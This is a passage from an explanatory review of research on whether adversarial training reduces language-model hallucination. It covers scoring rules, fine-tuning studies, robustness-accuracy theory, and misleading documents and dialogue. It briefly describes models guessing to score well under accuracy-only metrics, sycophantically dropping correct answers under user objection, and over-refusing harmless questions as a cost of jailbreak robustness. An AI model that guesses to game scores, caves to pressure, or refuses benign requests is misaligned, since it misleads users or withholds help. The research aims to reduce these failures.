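The *Nature* version tests four leading models from late 2025 on the SimpleQA questions. In a simple check, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows results before and after the check. The wrong-answer figures are differences between published scores, so rounding may put them off by a point.

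| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the check improved every model's score at every penalty for errors. Without the check, all four models had negative scores when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

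This shows that accuracy scores can discourage a remedy for hallucination, but not how much of the models' guessing comes from those scores. Measuring that would require comparing models trained under different scoring rules.

### What this means for adversarial training

Suppose a person's birthday appears only in an obituary that is missing from the model's training data. Rewording a question about the birthday or perturbing the question's embeddings doesn't supply the date. Only a training target that contains the date can do that, and such a target teaches the model nothing about the birthdays of people outside the training set.

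The error bound based on facts seen once in training holds for any training algorithm, so adding perturbations to pretraining wouldn't avoid it. A model can make fewer errors about such facts only by learning more of them or abstaining more often.

Adversarial training can even encourage guessing, depending on how it scores abstentions. If the user's task in OpenAI's GPT-Red training is a factual question and only the right answer earns the reward, "I don't know" earns the same as a false answer, while a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 of the reward on average. Giving abstentions 75% credit would have the same effect as a three-point penalty for errors.

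### Training on unfamiliar facts

Training a model on correct answers can also be risky. Some researchers suspected that fine-tuning a model to state facts it doesn't know would teach it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collected 17 answers per set, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

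The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and stopping after 5–10 passes through the data avoided most of the harm. With 50 passes, the unknown facts did serious damage. A copy trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the questions it had reliably known if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after the full 50 passes. Across all the mixtures, overall accuracy roughly followed a straight line:

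accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Both quantities are shares of the training set. Removing the unknown facts from the training data also prevented most of the damage.

These results fit the idea that the model was learning to guess, but a later replication points to a different cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a similar effect in small open models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak when half of the training facts were unknown, but stayed stable when all of them were known.

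Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers. If such training lowers accuracy by teaching the model to guess, both kinds of name should lower it by similar amounts. After a million invented facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the identifiers. The new facts seem to interfere with similar old ones. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece can lead the model to place Milan there too.

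This is good evidence that interference causes the forgetting. But the test only included questions the model used to answer correctly, so the experiment can't show whether the same training also makes a model more likely to attempt questions it could never answer correctly.

One remedy, a KL penalty, is already common in adversarial training. When Kaplan and colleagues added one, it cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights did not work nearly as well. A KL penalty also preserves the model's old mistakes along with its old knowledge. Refusal targets contain no new facts, so the risk of losing old knowledge applies mainly to adversarial training that rewards correct answers.

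### Training models to guess less

Other methods aim to reduce guessing directly. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) developed CASAL, which changes a single layer of the model. They ask the model each question ten times and class it as known if at least seven answers are right, or unknown if at least seven are wrong. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction inside the network. CASAL shifts each question's activations along this direction, further towards its own group, and trains the layer to produce the shifted values itself.

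With as few as 640 training questions, CASAL reduced hallucinations by about 30–40% on short factual questions. The hallucination rate was the share of unknown questions that the model tried to answer and got wrong. On questions the model knew, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 85.1% on one test set but changed by little more than a percentage point on two others.

VeriFY, by Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trains a model to check its own answers. The training examples are records of a check:

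1. The model answers a question.
2. A stronger model writes a second question to test the answer, for instance by rephrasing the original or asking about something the answer implies.
3. The model answers this second question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, now with the second question and its answer in view.
5. A judge model compares the two answers to the original question. The record ends with an answer if they agree and an abstention if they don't.

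Some training records contain false answers, which the model could learn to repeat. Altinisik and colleagues therefore exclude those answers from the loss but keep the checking steps. After training, the model runs the whole check on its own before it replies.

They report that VeriFY reduced factual hallucination rates by 9.7–53.3%. It also reduced recall, the share of questions a model still answers among those it knows, by 0.4–5.7%. The table below gives their counts for trivia questions, where some models changed more. "Refusal training", a simpler method, teaches a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong. The last column gives the score per 100 questions with the three-point penalty applied.

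| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None added | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% | 11.0 |
| | Refusal training | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% | 43.6 |
| | VeriFY | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 67.1% | 32.2% | 0.8% | −29.5 |
| | Refusal training | 52.9% | 7.9% | 39.1% | 29.2 |
| | VeriFY | 60.9% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 31.5 |
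| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 79.9% | 14.8% | 5.3% | 35.5 |
| | Refusal training | 70.2% | 9.5% | 20.3% | 41.7 |
| | VeriFY | 75.0% | 10.1% | 15.0% | 44.7 |

Both methods lower accuracy, so a leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank the original models first. Refusal training leaves slightly fewer errors than VeriFY but loses many more correct answers. On Gemma-2-9B, VeriFY removed 12.3 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 2.7 correct ones. But VeriFY relies on disagreement between answers, so it will tend to miss errors that a model repeats every time.

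A third method changes which answers training rewards. People who compare chatbot replies may prefer a confident "Sydney" to a plain "Canberra", and DPO training then teaches the model to prefer it too. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each reply as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred reply was false and the rejected one true, they swapped the two. They also changed the loss for pairs with one true and one false reply:

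−log σ( β(m − λ) )

Here m is how much training has strengthened the preference for the true reply, compared with the original model. Subtracting λ keeps the loss high until that preference is much stronger. When both replies are true or both are false, λ is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.

The hallucination rate fell in six of seven models, with the largest drop in Qwen3-8B, from 42.4% to 8.4%. In the seventh, Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. Standard DPO on the same kind of data raised the rate in five of the seven.

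GPT-4o-mini also graded the results, so the trained models may partly have learned what this judge accepts. Qwen2.5-14B's score on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, which is better evidence of improvement. The hallucination rate counts replies that the judge scored below 5 out of 10, so it doesn't show how many correct answers were lost.

### Facts that models know but misstate

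A supporter of robustness training can reply that many errors don't come from missing knowledge. If a model has learned the fact but fails to produce it, training it to answer correctly under more conditions might help.

The best measurement of how common this is comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), who tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. A fact counts as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the text before it in the article. It counts as known only if the model usually answers four questions about it correctly, with two wordings in each of two directions. For example, the model must say where the band Oasis played its first show and, in the other direction, which band played its first show at that club.

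Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed the four-question test on 26–34% of the facts when they answered immediately, and on 11–12% when they reasoned first. For GPT-5.2, more than 70% of the failures involved facts that were encoded but not recalled, and this share was larger in stronger models.

This seriously challenges the idea that missing knowledge causes most errors, at least for facts of this kind. However, Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, and developers are likely to include it in training data. The birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument are often much more obscure. The standard is also strict, since a model fails on a fact if it gets any of the four questions wrong.

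*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different test. A model must choose between two scientists, and separate questions cover the facts that decide the choice. In one Claude configuration, 60.66% of the wrong choices came on items where the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Complete ignorance of the deciding facts explained at most 5.5% of the errors.

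Such estimates depend heavily on how researchers test for knowledge. *HACK* (2025) counts a model as lacking the knowledge if none of its six answers to a question is correct. Calderon and colleagues might classify the same fact as encoded, because the original article gives the model much more context.

It's also unclear whether adversarial training would recover these facts. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed the article with natural rewordings and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. This suggests that ordinary rewording isn't the main obstacle to recall. But the tests compared averages, so some facts may be easier to recall with one wording and others with the other. Calderon and colleagues also didn't search for the most damaging wording. The result therefore doesn't rule out errors that an equivalent phrasing corrects, which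 *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats as a separate category.

The direction of the question and the rarity of the fact mattered more. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it reversed that order. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of encoded facts from the most popular pages but 63.3% from the least popular. Small changes to a question's wording or embeddings don't reproduce either difficulty. Adversarial training would need to include reversed questions and rare facts, with correct answers as the targets.

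Adversarial training would also have to compete with a simpler remedy, having the model reason before it answers. Without any further training, this let models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

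## The view that robustness costs accuracy

A third view is that adversarial training will make models less accurate on ordinary inputs. Some patterns that lead a model to the right answer are also easy for an attacker to reverse. To withstand attacks, the model has to stop relying on those patterns, so it has less information to use on ordinary inputs.

### One strong clue and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that robustness costs accuracy in an invented task. A classifier must decide whether each input belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature matches the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η for class +1 or −η for class −1, where η is small.

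With η = 0.04, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 52% of the time. But the average of 10,000 of them has the right sign more than 99.99% of the time, because the noise largely cancels out. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will therefore rely on the weak features.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by ε = 0.08, or 2η. This shifts the average of the weak features from 0.04 to −0.04, which is the average for the other class. A classifier that relies on them is now almost always wrong. The attacker can't reverse the strong feature, because that would take a change of 2.

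The theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the strong feature is right with probability p, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

Out of 1,000 ordinary inputs, the strong feature is wrong on 50 and so disagrees with the weak ones. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make only 10 errors, so it must follow the weak features in at least 40 of those 50 cases, or 80% of the time. Under attack, the strong feature is right on 950 inputs, and the reversed weak features disagree with it. The classifier can't distinguish these disagreements from the ordinary ones, so it again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time and gets at most 190 of the 950 inputs right. On the other 50 inputs every feature is wrong,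 so the classifier could be right only by answering against all of them, which would cause too many errors on ordinary inputs.

Adversarial training of a linear classifier on this task leaves it using only the strong feature, with 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs gets at most 19% on attacked ones. Compared with that best case, the adversarially trained classifier is 4 points less accurate on clean inputs and 76 points more accurate on attacked ones, so it makes fewer errors overall only if more than 5% of inputs are attacked.

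Unlimited training data wouldn't remove this trade-off, because it comes from the task itself. But when Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on small sets of images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as the training set grew and eventually became a loss.

One objection is that the attack changes the right answer. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) considers an input from class +1 whose strong feature is already wrong. Once the attacker reverses the weak features too, the whole input points to −1, so by that paper's definition it isn't a proper adversarial example. The objection also applies when the strong feature is correct, because in untampered data an input whose weak features average −0.04 almost certainly belongs to −1, whatever the strong feature indicates. The attack is like changing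 "Australia" to "Austria" in a question about capitals and still expecting the answer "Canberra". The theorem matters in practice only if real data contain weak patterns that an attacker can reverse without changing the right answer.

### Useful patterns that people don't see

The best evidence that such patterns exist comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and they call a useful feature non-robust if an attacker can reverse that correlation with permitted changes to the input.

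To isolate these features, they built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Take a photograph, such as one of a dog, and pick another class at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier labels the photograph "cat".
3. Store the altered photograph with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on the altered photographs, then test it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

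On CIFAR-10, where random guessing gets 10% right, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. The altered pixels must therefore have contained real information about cats. In a harder version, each class always got the same replacement label, so learning the visible shapes would mislead the network, but it still got 43.7% right.

This result is a problem for the view that hallucinations and adversarial failures have one cause. That view is true only if attacks exploit irrelevant features, which a model can ignore without losing accuracy. If attacks exploit predictive features instead, training a model to ignore those features removes the vulnerability but also makes the model get some answers wrong that it previously got right.

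*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks on non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit flaws in a particular network's weights. Fixing such a bug shouldn't reduce accuracy, because the network wasn't getting useful information from it.

### How TRADES sets the balance

If robustness and accuracy conflict, developers need a way to choose between them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the errors that a classifier makes under attack:

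robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Ordinary error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has an ordinary error of 6.32% and a boundary error of 19.97%, which add up to a robust error of 26.29%.

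The TRADES loss has a term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term compares the network's prediction for the unaltered image x with the correct label y. The second compares that prediction with the one for x′, the permitted alteration of x that changes the prediction most. Raising 1/λ gives more weight to keeping predictions stable.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with a line divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can move any point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, but no attack can increase its error. The loss is lower for the first classifier when 1/λ is close to zero and lower for the second when 1/λ is large.

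They also trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with different weights and a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

| Weight on stability (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

An increase from 0.1 to 1 gains about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while an increase from 1 to 5 gains only about one. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range, so the loss depends heavily on the task.

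The stability term never uses the correct label, so it doesn't penalize a network that classifies a dog as a cat both before and after the attack. A similar term would not correct a language model that always outputs Sydney as Australia's capital.

### Why the cost may not be inevitable

In both invented examples, the attacker can move an input far enough to reach the other class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is possible with real images. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 on some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the attacker is usually allowed to change each value by at most 0.031. They also found comfortable gaps in three other image collections, after setting aside a few duplicate or very noisy images.

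They then prove that with such gaps, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still closer to its own class than to any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

Building this classifier requires knowing where every possible image of each class lies, whereas a real network has to generalise from a sample. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the loss of accuracy appeared in generalisation. An adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.51% of the test images, while ordinary training gave 100% and 93.81%. Dropout helped, for example raising the clean accuracy of TRADES on photographs of house numbers from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy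 from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network with dropout was still more than 7 points behind ordinary training in clean accuracy.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off results from current training methods and isn't inherent. This is a good reply to the theorem but a weaker one to the experiment on mislabelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, a network that relies on fragile patterns for its accuracy will lose some accuracy when training removes those patterns.

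Recent theory also suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on the task. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, study classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary between two classes. Under certain conditions on the data, adversarial training moves the boundary away from the most accurate one by at most a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, or a constant times √ε if it has corners. They describe the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, but it applies to any classifier. The two results are compatible because such a bound guarantees little when ε is as large as the gap between the classes.

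The bound also holds for finite data, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of values in the input. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, the required number of examples is thousands of digits long. By contrast, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer (the type of network behind most language models) generally loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data. The classes in its task overlap, so the separation argument doesn't apply.

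More data helps in practice. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data. The extra images don't need human labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes robust self-training, in which an ordinary, accurate network labels the images and the robust network learns to match those labels and keep its predictions stable. This transfers both the ordinary network's accuracy and its mistakes to the robust one.

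### Adversarial images that raised clean accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used adversarial images solely to improve accuracy on clean ones. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Training a medium-sized network only on attacked images reduced its clean accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. They suspected that attacked and clean images have different statistics, and that this difference disrupts batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's activations using their average and spread across the batch.

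The AdvProp method trains a network on both clean and adversarial images, with separate normalisation statistics for each kind and all other weights shared. After training, the network uses only the statistics for clean images.

| Training on ImageNet | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| Clean and attacked images, shared statistics | 73.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvProp | 77.1% | 85.2% |

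The gains were larger on difficult photographs. EfficientNet-B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they fooled earlier classifiers. So training on adversarial images can reduce errors on unaltered inputs.

This doesn't show that a robust network can be more accurate, because Xie and colleagues don't report how AdvProp networks perform under attack. Most of their experiments also used attack budgets of at most 4/255, and small networks did best with the weakest attacks. When they ran the EfficientNet-B7 network on clean images with the settings for attacked ones, accuracy fell to 83.3%, lower than with ordinary training, so the benefit of the adversarial images depended on having separate settings for clean ones.

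### How large the cost is

Papers on robust classifiers usually omit the accuracy of a comparable undefended network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 90 networks on RobustBench, the only ones for which Bunzel found a published score for an undefended network of exactly the same design.

| Images and perturbation budget | Networks | Average change in clean accuracy (points) | Range (points) |
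|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 41 | −7.9 | −15.8 to −2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total distance | 9 | −4.0 | −7.0 to −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 10 | −14.0 | −21.5 to −6.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | −8.5 | −20.5 to +0.4 |

Only one of the 90 robust networks beat its undefended counterpart, by 0.39 points. The undefended scores come from different published sources and training recipes, so small differences mean little. The networks also date from 2024 or earlier. Still, the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

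Scaling up ordinary training is a slow way around the trade-off. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It found that ten times more data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%.

The training method matters more. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) compares two ways to fine-tune models that recognise where a photograph was taken. Its method, ARAFT, reached robust scores of 47.3% and 55.3% on two models while losing less than 5 points of clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training eventually reached 56.1% and 58.3%, but it had lost 13 to 14 points of clean accuracy by the time it overtook ARAFT. Starting adversarial training earlier may also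 help. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports little or no loss of clean accuracy when it begins during large-scale pretraining of vision-language models.

Adversarial training therefore commonly reduces accuracy in image classification, often by a large amount, but the reduction varies too much with the method and data to be a fixed consequence of robustness.

### Whether the argument applies to factual answers

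In image classification, an attacker may alter any input, so a classifier has to be accurate and robust on the same images. The theorem depends on this overlap because it assumes that the classifier can't distinguish an ordinary conflict between clues from one an attacker created.

In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker alters a harmful request. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats the two as separate problems, with small changes to images in one part and prompts that elicit "objectionable content" in another. Ordinary factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, are outside a jailbreak's threat model. If a model can tell them from harmful requests, it can learn to refuse the harmful requests under attack and answer the rest as before. Training against jailbreaks may still damage factual answers as a side effect, since refusals and facts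 depend on the same weights, but the theorem is no reason to expect this.

The theorem is more relevant to deciding which requests to refuse. Suppose the topic of a request reveals whether it is harmful 95% of the time, and tone and wording raise this to 99%. Attackers control the tone and wording, so a robust model would have to judge by topic alone, and its mistakes on ordinary requests would rise from 1% to 5%. Some of those mistakes would be refusals to answer harmless questions, such as which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, but these refusals wouldn't give the user false information.

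False documents fit the theorem much better. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model's memory is right 80% of the time, and documents are always right unless an attacker replaces them. The documents then correspond to the theorem's weak features, and the multiplier is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A model that achieves 99% accuracy by relying on documents can be right at most 4% of the time when an attacker replaces every one. A model that ignores documents is right 80% of the time with or without an attack, so full robustness lowers accuracy on ordinary questions by 19 points. Real attackers can rarely replace every document, so it makes sense for a model to discount documents only partly.

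Training against prompt injection avoids most of this loss of accuracy, because the model learns to ignore planted instructions, which seldom help answer the user's question.

Attackers can also reword any factual question. If the rewording keeps the meaning, the correct answer stays the same, so a model that has learned the capital of Australia can be both accurate and robust. A model that hasn't learned it may have only loose associations between words to rely on. These can be non-robust features too, since they make its guesses better than chance but depend on the wording. Training the model to ignore them could make its guesses worse, unless the training also rewards it for abstaining.

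## The view that training must target false answers directly

A fourth view is that adversarial training improves the behaviour it rewards and little else. On this view, rewarding a model for refusing harmful requests or ignoring planted instructions makes it better at those tasks but does little to reduce factual errors. To reduce those errors, training would have to use crafted inputs that provoke false answers, with the true answer or an abstention as the target.

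Training against prompt injection, for instance, doesn't teach a model to doubt a web page that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The model could learn to do that from training on such pages with "Canberra" as the target answer.

One risk of this approach is that a model can earn the reward with a cruder rule than its developers intended. It might learn to ignore documents, reject every premise or never change its answer. It would then do well on manipulated questions while getting worse at using correct documents and accepting true corrections. A good test therefore covers ordinary questions and helpful information as well as attacks.

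### Misleading documents

Jia and Liang showed in 2017 that adding distracting text to a passage could make models worse at answering questions about it. Retrieval systems face the same problem whenever they fetch a poor document. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, distinguish three kinds. For the question about Australia's capital, they would be:

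- an irrelevant page, for instance about penguins
- a relevant page without the answer, such as an article on Australian cities that never mentions the capital
- a counterfactual page, which names Sydney as the capital.

They made the counterfactual pages by taking a correct passage and replacing the answer with a wrong one.

Each training question comes in four versions, one with only a correct document and three that add one of the misleading kinds. The target is always the true answer. This is the min-max objective with a very small inner search, since the "attacker" only picks the worst of four options. The program computes the loss on all four versions and combines the largest and smallest:

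L = L_max + 0.1 × (L_max − L_min)²

The second term is a regulariser, meant to stop the model from specialising in one kind of document. The full loss is twice L plus the loss on a side task, in which the model classifies the kind of document it is given.

Here is one update with invented losses.

| Version of the question | Loss |
|---|---|
| Correct page only | 0.4 |
| Correct page and irrelevant page | 0.5 |
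| Correct page and relevant page without the answer | 0.9 |
| Correct page and counterfactual page | 1.6 |

The counterfactual version has the largest loss, so L = 1.6 + 0.1 × 1.2² = 1.744. Differentiating L shows what the update does:

gradient of L = 1.24 × (gradient of L_max) − 0.24 × (gradient of L_min)

The extra 0.24 comes from 2 × 0.1 × 1.2. The update pushes mainly towards the right answer on the counterfactual version. It also pushes slightly *against* the right answer on the version with only the correct page, because raising the loss on the easiest case also narrows the gap. The two middle versions affect only the side task. If the loss on the counterfactual version later falls to 0.8 and the others don't change, the version with the relevant page that lacks the answer becomes the worst case.

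Fang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on 4,500 questions and tested it on 3,000 others. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Training | Correct document only | With irrelevant document | With relevant document | With counterfactual document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 51.8% | 42.9% | 39.7% | 38.4% |
| Correct documents only | 74.0% | 72.7% | 66.3% | 65.4% |
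| All four versions | 80.2% | 81.2% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| Full method | 83.1% | 82.7% | 81.0% | 82.1% |

When the model is trained only on correct documents, a counterfactual document still lowers its score by 8.6 points. Training on all four versions reduces the drop to 0.9 points, and the full method reduces it to 1.0. Almost all of the protection therefore comes from training on misleading documents paired with the correct target. Picking the worst version, together with the regulariser and the side task, mostly raises accuracy on all inputs, including clean ones.

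The clean result favours this view, since a model trained on misleading documents also got better at using correct ones. Some of the gain may come from extra practice, because training on all four versions shows the model each question and its correct document four times. The regulariser pushes against the easiest version, but this did no visible harm. Without the regulariser, accuracy was 83.0% with only the correct document and 79.9% with an irrelevant one.

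However, the correct document was always present in these tests, so the model could succeed by finding the more plausible of two passages. The results are evidence of better reading, but they don't show what the model would do with a false page alone or whether it would name Canberra from memory.

A newer approach trains the retriever, the part of the system that chooses the documents. *RAGuard* (2026) fine-tunes the retriever on examples, 30% of which contain a poisoned passage, and leaves the answering model unchanged. The paper warns that the retriever may partly memorise the right passages for its training questions and be less reliable on new ones.

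### Misleading turns in a conversation

Earlier turns in a conversation can also mislead a model, even if they contain nothing false. *Mitigating Dialogue Hallucination for Large Vision Language Models via Adversarial Instruction Tuning* (Park, Qian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a styrofoam egg carton. The vision-language model LLaVA identified the carton as wood after a conversation in which it had called the design eco-friendly.

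An automated search looks for such conversations by using a second vision-language model to write natural-sounding questions about the picture. The search adds random noise to the embeddings of that model's prompt and keeps the changes that move LLaVA's final answer further from the correct one.

Adversarial instruction tuning inserts these exchanges into LLaVA's training conversations, along with general questions and questions about unrelated pictures. The target for the real question stays the same. Park and colleagues leave the model's answers in the inserted exchanges out of the loss. They tested this choice on IconQA, a set of questions about simple diagrams.

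| Accuracy on IconQA | No earlier dialogue | After an adversarial dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Trained, inserted answers count in the loss | 32.8% | 29.8% |
| Trained, inserted answers left out | 47.2% | 47.8% |

This is very direct evidence for the view. Both training runs use the same adversarial inputs, but rewarding the wrong part of the conversation lowers performance on ordinary questions by 14 points.

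Across three datasets of questions about images, an adversarial dialogue reduced the original LLaVA's average accuracy from 53.1% to 46.2%, and the trained model's from 54.1% to 51.2%. The trained model's one-point gain on ordinary questions isn't strong evidence of transfer, because its training data included thousands of examples from the same three datasets. The main comparison is also with the original LLaVA, not with a copy given the same extra training without misleading dialogues.

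The tests also include no *helpful* dialogue, such as a user mentioning earlier that the carton is styrofoam. A model that had learned to ignore everything before the last question would do well on this benchmark but would frustrate users who had already given it relevant details.

### Training a second model to be wrong

Adversarial training can also deliberately reward false answers. In *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) train a second model to hallucinate, then steer the main model away from what the second model would write.

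The second model learns from a collection of hallucinated answers. During training, a one-step attack perturbs the embeddings of each input in the direction that makes the hallucinated answer less likely, and the model learns to give that answer anyway. The aim is a model that is wrong in more varied and more plausible ways. When the main model answers a question, the program scores each possible next token by comparing the two:

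score = log P(token | main model) − λ × log P(token | hallucinating model)

Suppose the main model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4, while the hallucinating model gives them 0.8 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the subtraction is equivalent to dividing the main model's probabilities by the hallucinating model's, which gives 0.625 for "Sydney" and 4 for "Canberra". After rescaling, "Canberra" has a probability of about 86%. A filter first removes tokens that are much less likely under the main model than its most likely token. Otherwise a nonsense word could score highest because its probability under the hallucinating model is close to zero.

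Sheng and colleagues separated the contribution of the adversarial step by training the hallucinating model in three ways.

| Correct answers | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 37.6% | 46.5% | 23.5% |
| With a hallucinating model, no perturbations | 46.3% | 50.9% | 26.2% |
| With a hallucinating model, random perturbations | 38.3% | 50.9% | 26.3% |
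| With a hallucinating model, adversarial perturbations | 50.1% | 51.2% | 26.6% |

The gains on TriviaQA and Natural Questions show that the method reduces factual errors on ordinary questions. TruthfulQA is a less typical test, since its questions target popular misconceptions. The adversarial step accounts for only 3.7 of the 12.4 points gained there, and about 0.3 points on each of the other two sets. These figures may overstate its effect, because the best result for each test was chosen from runs on several kinds of training data, and the adversarial version also had three perturbation sizes to choose from. When trained on question-answering examples, the adversarial version scored 43.1% on TruthfulQA, below the 46.3% without perturbations.

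Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, stayed at 47.2%. Sheng and colleagues didn't test manipulated questions, misleading documents or corrections from users. The main model gets no adversarial training, so the gains can't show that such training makes a model more truthful.

### User pressure

Chatbots often abandon a correct answer when a user objects. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It looks easy to train away, because developers can write the objections themselves and reward the model for keeping its correct answer.

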